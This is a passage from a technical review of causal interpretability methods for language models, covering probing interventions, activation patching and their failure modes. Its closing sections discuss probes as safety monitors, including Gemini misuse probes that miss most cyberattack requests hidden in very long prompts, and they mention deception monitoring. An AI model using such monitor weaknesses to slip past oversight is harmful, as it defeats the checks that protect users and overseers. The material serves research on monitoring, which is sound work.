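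A second control supports this doubt. Elazar and colleagues gave the correct label back to the model as an extra input and retrained the prediction step. If the erasure had removed only that label, accuracy should have returned to normal. Accuracy did recover for the 12 parts of speech, but for dependency labels it reached only 74% with the word visible, compared with 94% originally, and 20% with the word masked, compared with 57%. The erasure had evidently removed other information too.

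The effect of erasing a property also depended on the layer. In the masked test, erasing phrase boundaries made little difference in the last layer but had some effect in layers 5 to 7, so BERT may use them earlier and no longer need them at the end. Erasing the 12 parts of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and in layer 12, although probes could read them accurately only towards the last layers. A property is therefore not necessarily most useful to the model where it is easiest to decode. This is a problem for studies that choose a layer by probe accuracy and then assume the model uses the property there.

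### Removing three dimensions instead of hundreds

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, found a way to do less collateral damage. Instead of removing every direction that predicts a property, they looked for the smallest subspace from which a probe could still read it. Three dimensions of BERT's last layer were enough to distinguish verb forms, and four were enough for types of noun. They removed each subspace with the same kind of projection as before:

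*N* = *I* − *UU*ᵀ

The columns of *U* are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace.

They tested the edits on sentences such as "The author that the senators hurt is okay", masking either the subject or the verb. Removing the verb subspace weakened BERT's preference for the right verb form but didn't affect its choice of noun, and removing the noun subspace did the reverse, so each edit serves as a control for the other. Both removed less than 1% of the dimensions. BERT's predictions about the kind of word that was missing largely survived, as the total probability it gave to verbs in the verb's place fell only from 0.54 to 0.50. INLP produced the same pattern with larger but less controlled effects.

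However, the experiment edited the last layer's representation of the masked word. By that point the prediction is largely determined, so a subspace that distinguishes "is" from "are" may encode little more than the answer. The experiment shows that BERT's output depends on these few dimensions, but not that earlier layers use them to compute agreement.

### Rewriting syntax instead of erasing it

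Erasure can show only that a model does worse without some information. Counterfactual edits allow a sharper test. They change a property from one value to another, so the grammar predicts which way the output should move. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, introduced a method of this kind called AlterRep and applied it to sentences such as

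The skater the officers love [MASK] happy.

The missing verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". If BERT used its encoding of clause boundaries, editing that encoding to mark the verb as inside the clause should make BERT more likely to predict "are", which agrees with "officers". The opposite edit should make "is" more likely.

Ravfogel and colleagues first used INLP to find eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. For training, they matched sentences like "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" with sentences like "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", so that the same word appeared inside and outside a relative clause. They used only past-tense verbs whose forms are the same for singular and plural subjects, to keep information about number out of the subspace.

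AlterRep splits the activation *h* into *h*ₙ, which is what would remain after INLP, and a part along each direction *w*. It then makes all the directions agree:

*h*⁺ = *h*ₙ + α Σ |*w*·*h*| *w* (inside the clause)

*h*⁻ = *h*ₙ − α Σ |*w*·*h*| *w* (outside the clause)

Suppose there were only one direction, *w* = (1, 0), and the word's activation were (−1, 2), which the probe classifies as "outside". With α = 4, the value that Ravfogel and colleagues used, *h*⁺ is (4, 2) and *h*⁻ is (−4, 2). The first number crosses the boundary in *h*⁺ and moves further from it in *h*⁻, while the second stays the same.

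In the middle layers of several sizes of BERT, the edits changed the verb as the grammar predicts. Edits in other layers did not have the predicted effect, even though probes could detect clause boundaries in every layer. In BERT-base, directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked to a considerable extent on others, which suggests that BERT represents relative clauses as an abstract category. This is among the best evidence that a language model uses decoded syntax, because the edits controlled the verb's number even though the probes' training sentences contained no information about it. However, the evidence concerns one binary property, whereas the structural probe recovers the distances between all pairs of words.

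Editing a whole tree is harder, because different words' activations have to move in different directions. "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", for example, has two parses, because "with the telescope" can attach to "saw" or "boy". In 2021, Mycal Tucker, Peng Qian and Roger Levy made such edits by using a probe's gradient to push activations towards a different parse, much as Giulianelli and colleagues did with a single label. According to Agarwal and colleagues, these edits could change a model's behaviour in predictable ways, but the effects were not robust across models or probes. The direct evidence that models use whole parse trees is therefore much weaker than the evidence on clause boundaries.

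### Completeness and selectivity

All these experiments assume that the edit changed the intended property and nothing else. Critics have disputed both parts of that assumption. After an erasure, a model may recover the property from traces that a linear probe misses. Elazar and colleagues found this in their own experiments. When they erased parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. An edit may also damage properties merely correlated with the target, so a change in behaviour could be wrongly attributed to the target.

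Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turned these two worries into measurements. They trained separate validation probes, on data that the editing method never used, and applied them to the edited activations. Completeness measures how close the validation probe's output for the target property is to the intended result. For an edit from singular to plural, the intended result is a probability of 1 for "plural", and

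completeness = 1 − δ

where δ is the distance between the actual and the intended probabilities, half the sum of the absolute differences. If the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, δ is 0.1 and completeness is 0.9. For an erasure, the intended result is an even split between the *k* possible values, and

completeness = 1 − *k*δ/(*k* − 1)

If the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 after an erasure, δ is 0.4 and completeness is only 0.2.

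Selectivity measures how little the edit changes the validation probe's output for other properties, where 1 means no change. Hewitt and Liang use the same term for a different measure, which compares a probe's accuracy on real and random labels. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an edit that does nothing scores zero despite its perfect selectivity.

Canby and colleagues compared six methods on subject-verb agreement in BERT. In sentences like "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door", the edits targeted the number of the subject, "boy". The property that should stay the same was the number of "keys". These are the results for the last layer, with each method at its best strength:

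| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (changes the value along linear directions) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Three gradient methods (change the value with a non-linear probe) | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |
| INLP (erases linear directions) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (erases a subspace of minimal size) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method combined high completeness with high selectivity in every layer. The gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. More reliable edits generally had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb. At most of the strengths tested, AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy from 98.6% to nearly zero.

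In the relative-clause experiment, AlterRep had no grammatical effect in BERT's early layers, but that may be because linear edits work poorly there, not because BERT doesn't use clause boundaries. Canby and colleagues warn that evidence for linear representations in a model's last layer may not carry over to earlier layers, where non-linear edits worked better.

Canby and colleagues' main remedy is to change a property's value instead of erasing it. In their experiment, AlterRep, which changes the value, was far more complete than INLP, which erases it, even though both used the same probes. They attribute the gap to the fact that every subject in an English sentence has grammatical number. An activation with number erased therefore corresponds to no possible input, whereas changing "boy" to "boys" gives an ordinary sentence. They argue that critics who dismissed probe-based interventions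 altogether had tested only erasure.

The argument is plausible, but the completeness scores exaggerate the gap. Suppose an erasure removed all information about number, and the validation probe, given unfamiliar activations, assigned "singular" a probability of 0.9 for every sentence. The erasure would have succeeded, because the probe could no longer distinguish singular from plural subjects, but the completeness score would be 0.2. Canby and colleagues acknowledge that validation probes may be inaccurate on activations of a kind absent from their training data. Checking whether the probe can still distinguish the two groups would show whether the erasure failed or the probe was inaccurate. Their selectivity score is also limited because it covers only one other property, so an edit could preserve the grammatical number of "keys" while damaging much else.

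### Interventions in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use erasure to study syntax. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) applies a newer erasure method to test whether Transformers rely on syntactic features when they handle new combinations of familiar parts. More of the recent studies replace information instead of removing it, and compare the edits with better alternatives.

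*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) approximates activations with tensor products, which are tables that bind each word to a role, and then edits parts of them. The roles can be defined by sentence structure or by word order alone. Roles based on word order also fitted the activations reasonably well, so the quality of the fit couldn't show which description matched what the networks do. An intervention experiment on turning sentences into the passive and changing their tense did distinguish the two, because edits that followed sentence structure succeeded while edits that followed only word order mostly failed. The same approach could in principle decide between the two annotation schemes that Kulmizev and colleagues compared.

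*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) adapts Hewitt and Liang's control to interventions. It trains edits for three syntactic phenomena and compares them with edits trained on random labels, because a flexible editing method may learn to force almost any output, just as a flexible probe may memorise almost any labels. The study also checks first that the models prefer the grammatical continuation, because otherwise there would be no grammatical behaviour for the edits to explain.

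The choice of layer also matters when measuring effects in current models. Chen and Chin swapped the activations of main verbs, measured the change in the structural probe's distances, and found that the shifts were concentrated near one layer. They chose that layer from the probe's readings before any swap, which avoids picking it to suit the result. But they report the largest significant shift among that layer and its two neighbours, which favours large effects.

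Even an edit that improves a model's behaviour may work for the wrong reason. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) concludes that "a clean intervention in activation space is not yet a clean causal explanation" after examining edits that remove a "language" subspace from multilingual models. These edits can make the models better at reasoning problems, but this doesn't establish that they separate reasoning from language, because switching to English or Chinese can also raise accuracy. To test this, the study switched only the worked examples and the answer cue in the prompt to one of those languages, leaving the problem unchanged. When an answer also had to be in the language of the problem to count as correct, the edit with the highest accuracy did worse. Some information about language also survived the removal.

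Random controls are just as important when an intervention targets part of the network instead of a direction. Some attention heads, the components that move information between words, consistently link verbs to their subjects. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) intervened on these heads and on randomly selected ones. On one measure, the subject-verb heads had only a marginally larger effect than the random heads. On a measure that covers the model's probabilities for all possible next words, their effect was significantly larger. The heads do influence the model's predictions, but their attention patterns alone suggest a role much more specific to subject-verb agreement than the first measure supports.

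## Causal tests in mechanistic interpretability: patching, swapping and their failures

Most of the interventions described so far rely on a probe to choose what to edit, so a poor probe can spoil the experiment. Activation patching doesn't need a probe. The researcher runs the model on two inputs and copies an activation from one run into the other. Because the model computed the copied activation, the researcher doesn't have to know in advance how the model encodes the property of interest.

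### Patching a subject

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, use pairs of sentence beginnings like this one:

- The author near the senators (next word: "is")
- The authors near the senators (next word: "are")

To patch the subject, a researcher runs the model on the second text and saves the activation of "authors" at some layer. The researcher then runs the first text and replaces the activation of "author" at the same layer with the saved one. The later layers compute as usual from the altered activation. If it carries the subject's number and the model uses that information, "are" should become more likely relative to "is". The change in log-odds measures the effect:

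effect = log [*P*′(are) / *P*′(is)] − log [*P*(are) / *P*(is)]

Here *P* is the model's probability for a word without the patch and *P*′ its probability with the patch. Suppose the model gives "is" 40% and "are" 2% without the patch, and "is" 5% and "are" 30% with it. The ratio of "are" to "is" rises from 0.05 to 6, so the effect is log 120, or about 4.8. An effect of zero means that the patch did not change the ratio.

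*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) introduced this kind of experiment for language models. The method comes from statistics, where it separates a treatment's direct effect from its indirect effects. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches, and the aspirin patients take for them may affect the disease too. In a language model, the change to the input is the treatment, and a single neuron can be an intermediate step, like the aspirin, through which the change affects the output.

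Vig and colleagues' running example is the prompt "The nurse said that", after which GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. The total effect is the relative change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the word "nurse" but set that neuron to the value it takes for "man". Most of the gender bias passed through a small part of the network. They also note that researchers can run a network on the same sentence repeatedly, whereas in medicine nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

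Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied the method to subject-verb agreement, with 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. When the subject was right beside the verb, changing the subject's number had a total effect of 1,000 to 5,000 in GPT-2, depending on the model's size, but close to zero in networks with random weights. Nouns between the subject and verb reduced the effect, but adverbs increased it, perhaps because an adverb signals that a verb is coming.

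They then patched neurons one at a time. GPT-2 and a similar model, Transformer-XL, appeared to have two mechanisms for agreement, one active only when the subject and verb were adjacent. A third model, XLNet, used the same mechanism throughout. The neurons that mattered most also overlapped more between structures that people would consider grammatically similar.

Finlayson and colleagues cited Hewitt and Manning's syntax-probing results when they predicted that the effects in this experiment would peak in the upper-middle layers. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) recommend using probes only in this way, to generate hypotheses for causal experiments to test.

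### Swapping one variable

Patching can also test a hypothesis about the steps of a computation. Causal abstraction, a framework that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed from 2021, compares a network with a simple algorithm that might describe it. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first adds the first two and stores their sum in a certain activation. In a test called an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3, the base input, but replaces that activation with the one from 4 + 5 + 6, the source input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should add 3 to the stored 9 and answer 12. The base answer would be 6 and the source answer 15, so a result of 12 is hard to explain in any other way.

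One activation usually holds more than one variable. In the pair about the author, only the subject's number differs, so copying the whole activation does no harm. If the source sentence were about teachers, the patch would also copy the information that they teach. Distributed alignment search (DAS), from the same group, looks for the part of the activation to swap. In its simplest form it learns one direction *a* of length one, and the altered activation is

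*h*′ = *h*(base) + (*a*·*h*(source) − *a*·*h*(base)) *a*

This replaces the base activation's component along *a* with the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to *a* unchanged. For example, if *a* = (1, 0), the base activation is (−1, 2) and the source activation is (3, 5), then the result is (3, 2).

DAS finds *a* by gradient descent, keeping the model frozen and adjusting *a* until the swap makes the model predict the source sentence's next word. The structural probe learned from hand-parsed trees, whereas DAS learns from what the model should output after the swap, so it looks for directions that affect behaviour. Manning, who co-developed the structural probe, also co-wrote pyvene, the software library Arora and colleagues used to run their swaps.

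### CausalGym

Arora and colleagues used grammar to compare methods for finding directions. They turned an existing collection of grammatical tests into 29 tasks with many sentence pairs each, and ran them on nine models from the Pythia family, with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Each method supplied a direction *a* from 400 training examples per task. Arora and colleagues put all the directions into the same swap formula and measured the change in log-odds on 100 new examples. They took the word position with the largest effect in each layer and averaged over layers. These are the results for the largest model:

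| Source of the direction | Effect on log-odds | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference of means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| *k*-means clustering | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| PCA | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

An effect of 3.42 multiplies the odds of the new word over the old one by about 31, and an effect of 9.95 multiplies them by about 21,000. The linear probe came second in all nine models. This is good evidence for probing, because it shows that a direction trained only to classify inputs often also changes the model's grammatical predictions.

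The selectivity column adapts Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to interventions. Arora and colleagues replaced the correct next words with arbitrary ones, so a swap might have to make the model output "dog" instead of "give". No grammatical mechanism links a plural subject to "dog", but DAS still found directions that produced such outputs. Subtracting this effect from the effect on the real task removed most of DAS's advantage. In all six models with at least 160 million parameters, the linear probe was more selective than DAS.

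This comparison is somewhat unfair to DAS. The other methods find their directions without using the model's output, so they use the same direction whether the required words are "is" and "are" or "give" and "dog". There is no reason to expect that direction to affect the second pair, so the control can hardly lower these methods' scores. Only DAS trains a new direction for the arbitrary words. The control still shows that a large effect after DAS training is weak evidence of a mechanism, since the training can create effects where no mechanism should exist. DAS even found effects in an untrained Pythia model.

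Arora and colleagues also traced how information moves through the model. English allows "any" after "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", but not if the sentence begins with "The athlete". In the one-billion-parameter Pythia, the swap had to target different words in different layers, as the information about the negation moved from the start of the sentence to "that" in early layers, to "has" in middle layers and to "landed" in later ones. In earlier versions of the model, saved during training, the information went straight to the end of the sentence. The intermediate steps appeared later in training, in distinct stages. Probing directions gave similar results for which words mattered in each layer.

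### Questions, clefts and relative clauses

Linguists have long argued that superficially different sentences share an underlying structure. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked" although it comes earlier. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. The cleft sentence "It was the boy that the man liked" has the same relation between "the boy" and "liked". *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) used DAS to test whether models treat seven such constructions alike.

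They paired each sentence with one that has no gap. "I know who the man liked" can end there, while "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him". They trained a direction on some constructions so that swapping along it would make the model predict the full stop instead of the object, then tested it on a construction left out of training. If the model had a separate mechanism for each construction, the swap should fail on the new one.

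In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, the swaps transferred well to most of the held-out constructions, and results for two larger models were similar. Two controls showed much less transfer. One was subject-verb agreement, which also connects distant words but involves no gap. The other used verbs that do or do not take an object, to check that the swap wasn't just making a full stop more likely. In single-clause sentences, the effects on held-out constructions were larger than those on both controls at every word position.

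The transfer was stronger when the fillers were of the same type, "who" or "what", even though this distinction plays no part in most accounts of the grammar. Directions trained on single-clause sentences also worked poorly in the middle of sentences with a second clause between filler and gap. Boguraev and colleagues found that mechanisms tended to transfer from common constructions to rarer ones, but this pattern is tentative because they tested only seven constructions and found some clear exceptions. Their sentences all came from templates that align word by word.

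*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) objects that learned methods such as DAS can overfit, and that neither Boguraev and colleagues' study nor CausalGym sufficiently tested whether its directions generalise to new kinds of data. The objection is stronger against CausalGym, since the Boguraev study at least tested on unseen constructions. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), which studies how models learn these dependencies, accepts the Boguraev result as evidence of a shared representation. That result goes further than the structural probe's results in one respect, because it shows that an edit learned on one construction changes the model's predictions on another. But each swap changes one binary property rather than a whole tree, as did the edits to clause boundaries in BERT.

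### Dormant pathways

A causal experiment can succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose an activation has two values. The first is 1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one, but no later layer uses it. Raising the second would make the model prefer "are", but in ordinary text it is always 0. A probe could decode grammatical number from this activation, although the model does not use that information there. Swapping the whole activation confirms this, because changing (−1, 0) to (1, 0) does not change the output.

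Now we swap only along the direction *a* = (1, 1)/√2. The source and base activations differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along *a* is (1, 1). Adding it to the base gives (0, 1), which raises the second number from 0 to 1, so the model now predicts "are". The swap has carried information from the first number, which does not affect the output, into the second, which does but is normally inactive. No other direction would raise the second number further, so DAS would choose this one. Changing the encoding of grammatical number would then change the output as expected, even though the model does not use that encoding.

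Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described this problem in 2023 and called it an interpretability illusion. Lin and Liu (2026) recount one of the 2023 results in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. Patching along what seemed to be the right direction for a feature had the expected effect, but so did activating a perpendicular direction in the same subspace.

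Sharkey and colleagues note that the finding is disputed. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including developers of DAS, replied in 2024 that even explanations most researchers would accept can meet the definition of an illusion. They also attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions.

A second small example shows why the boundary is hard to draw. Suppose two numbers both go from −1 to 1 when the subject becomes plural, and the model chooses "are" when their sum exceeds 0.5. Changing either number alone brings the sum only to 0, so neither seems to matter, though the model uses both. Swapping the whole activation distinguishes this case from a dormant pathway, because the swap changes the model's choice here but not in the earlier example. A partial swap with a much larger effect than the full one is therefore a warning sign of a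 dormant pathway.

### Flexible maps and backup components

The swap formula assumes that a variable lies along a line. Causal abstraction doesn't require this, and a network need not store its variables linearly, so one might allow any mapping between activations and the algorithm's variables. Méloux and colleagues cite a proof by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that if any mapping is allowed, causal abstraction methods can produce explanations even for random networks.

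The reason is similar to Pimentel and colleagues' argument about information. If every input has its own activation, an unrestricted map can recover the input from its activation and compute whatever variable the algorithm needs. It can then carry out a swap by returning the activation of another input that leads to the required output. Because the map itself computes the algorithm, the test can succeed for almost any network. As with probes, requiring the map to be linear limits how much it can compute. Linearity is not a complete safeguard, though, since DAS found effects even in an untrained Pythia.

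Other experiments miss a component that matters. To test whether a component is necessary, researchers often ablate it, which means removing its output or replacing it with an uninformative value. Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the log-odds of "are", and a second head could have the same effect but is normally inactive. If the second head adds 2.5 once the first is removed, the ablation lowers the log-odds by only 0.5, a sixth of what the first head contributed. McGrath and colleagues found this kind of compensation in 2023 and named it the hydra effect. Amnesic probing can have the same problem, since a model may rely on a property but still have another way to make the prediction once that property is removed.

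Patching and ablation test different things. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that a successful patch shows only that changing a component is sufficient to change the output on average, not that the component is necessary or the only one with this effect. They recommend both restoring a component in a corrupted run and corrupting it in a normal one.

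The results also depend on how researchers measure the effect. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, warn that switching between measures can change which components look most important. Suppose one patch raises the probability of "are" from 0.1% to 5%, and another raises it from 30% to 60%, while the probability of "is" hardly changes. In percentage points, the second patch has about six times the effect of the first. But the first raises the log-odds of "are" over "is" by 3.9, and the second by only 0.7. Neither measure is wrong, but a researcher who tried both and reported only one could make either patch look more important. The choice of the second input matters too, because an odd sentence can push the activations outside the range that occurs in normal use.

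### Detecting a concept and steering with it

A direction that detects a property well may be poor at changing it, as Zou and colleagues found when they tried to steer with logistic regression. CausalGym reports an extreme case with linear discriminant analysis, which multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix. This is the best linear way to separate two groups if both have the same bell-shaped spread, but swapping along the resulting direction had almost as little effect as swapping along a random one.

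The swap formula suggests why. In the earlier example of true and false statements, the two versions differed by (3, 0), but the best direction for telling them apart was (1, −1). Swapping along that direction would add only (1.5, −1.5), which is half of the intended change in the first coordinate and an unintended change in the second. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the best direction for detection can be nearly perpendicular to the actual change, so a swap along it barely moves the activation. The small training sets may also have contributed, because a covariance matrix is hard to estimate from 400 examples.

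In CausalGym, the linear probe beat the difference of means at changing the output, even though the probe also learns to detect. This is the reverse of Zou and colleagues' result. The best direction apparently depends on the concept, the model and the kind of edit, so each use needs its own test.

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, scores detection and steering separately. The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts. The most effective steering method was to ask for the concept in the prompt, without editing activations. A developer who only wants to change what a model writes may therefore not need a concept direction, but a direction that steers badly may still be useful for monitoring a model.

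Successful steering doesn't prove that the model uses the concept. Joshi and colleagues argue that a vector that reliably makes a model refuse requests is a "control handle" for refusal. It may mix several concepts, or make the model refuse through a process it never uses on its own. To claim that the model has an internal variable for refusal, they would want the same vector to work on other kinds of data and combine predictably with other edits.

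### Proposed standards

Researchers have responded to these failures by proposing common standards, but none of them is binding. Lan and colleagues write that the field has no standard system for auditing experiments. They cite two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same network behaviour. A third paper later showed that both were partly right and that they could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results, and gradually derive guidelines from them. They don't want the guidelines to become a checklist that certifies a study as correct.

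Sharkey and colleagues ask researchers to treat every description of a component as a hypothesis. Their review lists several ways to test one:

- predict what will happen when someone removes or activates the component
- predict unusual failures of the model
- replace the component with a handmade substitute
- apply the method to a network whose workings are known because people wrote its weights
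- use the explanation for a practical task and compare it with the best alternative method

The last of these is the most demanding, and according to the review, interpretability tools have not proved consistently useful in such comparisons. The review has 29 authors, some from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which gives it some authority, but it sets research priorities rather than rules.

Joshi and colleagues' paper, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), sorts claims by the three levels that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes in causal reasoning. For subject-verb agreement, they would look like this:

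- Association: a probe can predict the subject's number from an activation.
- Intervention: swapping that activation makes "are" more likely, on average over the test sentences.
- Counterfactual: in one particular sentence where the model wrote the wrong verb, a different activation would have led to the right one.

Evidence from one level does not support claims at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues applied this rule to 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The figure depends heavily on how they interpret verbs. They treat "encodes" as a word that can have a counterfactual meaning, whereas Hewitt used it in 2019 for what a probe can extract. They acknowledge that such wording may only reflect the habits of the field.

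They describe counterfactual claims, the highest level, as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, but Vig and colleagues had stressed that one can rerun a network on the same input under any intervention. Giulianelli and colleagues did so when they corrected an LSTM's choice of verb in a single sentence. However, a rerun doesn't show which edit corresponds to "the same sentence with a plural subject", or what else should stay fixed during that edit. In the dormant pathway case, a researcher makes these choices wrongly.

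Lin and Liu take their model from economics, where researchers who claim a causal effect have to state the assumptions behind the claim. They want interpretability researchers to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and how the evidence supports it. In a numbered section of the main text, researchers would list the assumptions, describe what would count against each, and explain how the conclusions would change if one failed. For the patch on "author", the list would include the assumptions that the patch activates no dormant pathway and that the odds of "are" over "is" fairly measure agreement. They recommend that the main machine learning conferences add these requirements to their submission checklists.

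To show the need, Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers. None had a section on such assumptions, and eight relied at least partly on a performance score in place of a justification for their causal claim. Lin and Liu chose the papers themselves, and one person did the coding. None of the 30 papers in a further audit had such a section either, but this adds little because the coders read only abstracts and basic details, so they could not have seen one in the main text. The proposal doesn't depend on these counts. Makelov's illusion supports it better, because reviewers would have known what to check if papers had stated an assumption about dormant pathways.

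In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, also an ICML paper, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to research on deception, scheming and other human-like failures. They ask for different evidence for claims about what a model does, claims about the practical impact, and claims about internal causes. They too say that their framework is not meant to keep papers out.

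Shared benchmarks also put pressure on researchers, because a new method has to compete with older ones on the same tasks. CausalGym compares methods on grammar tasks, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, ranks them on public leaderboards. Taking part is voluntary, and scores reflect only what the tasks measure. Without the control that Arora and colleagues added, for example, CausalGym's main score would have ranked DAS far ahead of every other method. The random-network test that Méloux and colleagues propose is also limited, since it would catch some of these failures but not a dormant pathway that exists only in the trained model.

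Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs causal explanations. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for a pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose measurable tasks that stand in for the final goal and judge a method by its success on them. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it carries over to the final goal, which depends on why the method worked. As an example, they cite Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that probes built on sparse autoencoder features failed when the data changed. The pragmatic view is easier to defend when users can keep checking a method's results against known outcomes than when the method is meant to detect a property such as deception, where they may have no independent way of knowing that it has failed.

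## Evidence from frontier models: probes as monitors and as explanations

Google now runs probes on user-facing versions of its Gemini models to flag misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks. An expert can check such a probe by reading the requests it flags. Other researchers want probes to flag lies, which are harder to check because a lie depends on what the model treats as true. Both kinds of probe are monitors, which only have to flag the right cases on new data. A probe used as an explanation must also show what the model computes and how that affects its output, so it must pass more of the tests described earlier.

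| Test | For a monitor | For an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Data from new sources | essential | shows whether the finding extends beyond one dataset |
| Comparison with a method that reads only text | shows whether the probe is worth using | shows whether activations add anything to the text |
| Random labels, or a limit on the probe's size | optional if results on new data are good | needed, because the probe may compute the property itself |
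| Untrained network | optional | needed for claims about what the model learned |
| Changing the activations | optional | needed for claims about what the model uses |

A monitor can therefore use a large, flexible probe. It doesn't matter if the probe does part of the computation itself, as long as it gives the right answers on new data. Pimentel and colleagues' advice to use the most accurate probe available suits monitoring well.

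The two claims are harder to separate when nobody can check the monitor's answers. Gupta and colleagues accept behavioural evidence alone as a reason to start monitoring a model. But they want safety arguments to rest on evidence about internal causes when those arguments must hold under distribution shift, meaning on data unlike the training and test data. A deception monitor has to work on such data.

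### Misuse probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect cyberattack requests sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read the model's activations at one middle layer for each token of the user's input, but not for the model's reply. The task is difficult because attacks resemble legitimate security work. For example, a student's question about how a past data breach happened can look much like a request for help with a new one.

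The main alternative to a probe is a prompted classifier, a second language model that receives the request with instructions to judge it. If the classifier is as capable as the model it monitors, running it on every request could double the cost of the service. A probe is far cheaper because it reuses activations the model already computes.

Earlier probe designs failed on long inputs. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and the long test prompts averaged more than 900,000, mostly computer code. A standard linear probe scores every token and averages the scores:

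*f* = (1/*n*) Σⱼ *w*·*x*ⱼ

Here *x*ⱼ is the activation of token *j* and *n* is the number of tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 4, and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 150 tokens, the average is (400 − 50)/150, or about 2.3, and the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, and the probe misses it. An attention probe uses a weighted average and learns which tokens to weight most, but hundreds of thousands of small weights can still outweigh a few large ones.

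Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution. The MultiMax probe, one of Kramár and colleagues' new designs, does so with several sets of weights, called heads, and adds up the results:

*f* = Σₕ maxⱼ (*v*ₕ·*y*ⱼ)

Here *v*ₕ holds the weights of head *h*, and *y*ⱼ is the token's activation after it has passed through a small neural network. However, the more tokens a prompt has, the more likely it is that one of them scores high by chance. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest of these averages:

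*f* = maxₜ (Σ αⱼ*v*ⱼ / Σ αⱼ), with *j* running from *t* − 9 to *t*

In this formula, *v*ⱼ is the score of token *j* and αⱼ is its attention weight. One odd token usually has less influence than it would under a plain maximum, and text outside the window cannot dilute the score.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
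| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
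| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. All the other probes in the table were trained only on short prompts. The probe's design mattered much more than luck in training. Picking the best of 100 training runs typically lowered the weighted error by 0.3 percentage points, while a typical run of the best design beat a typical run of the averaging probe by almost four points.

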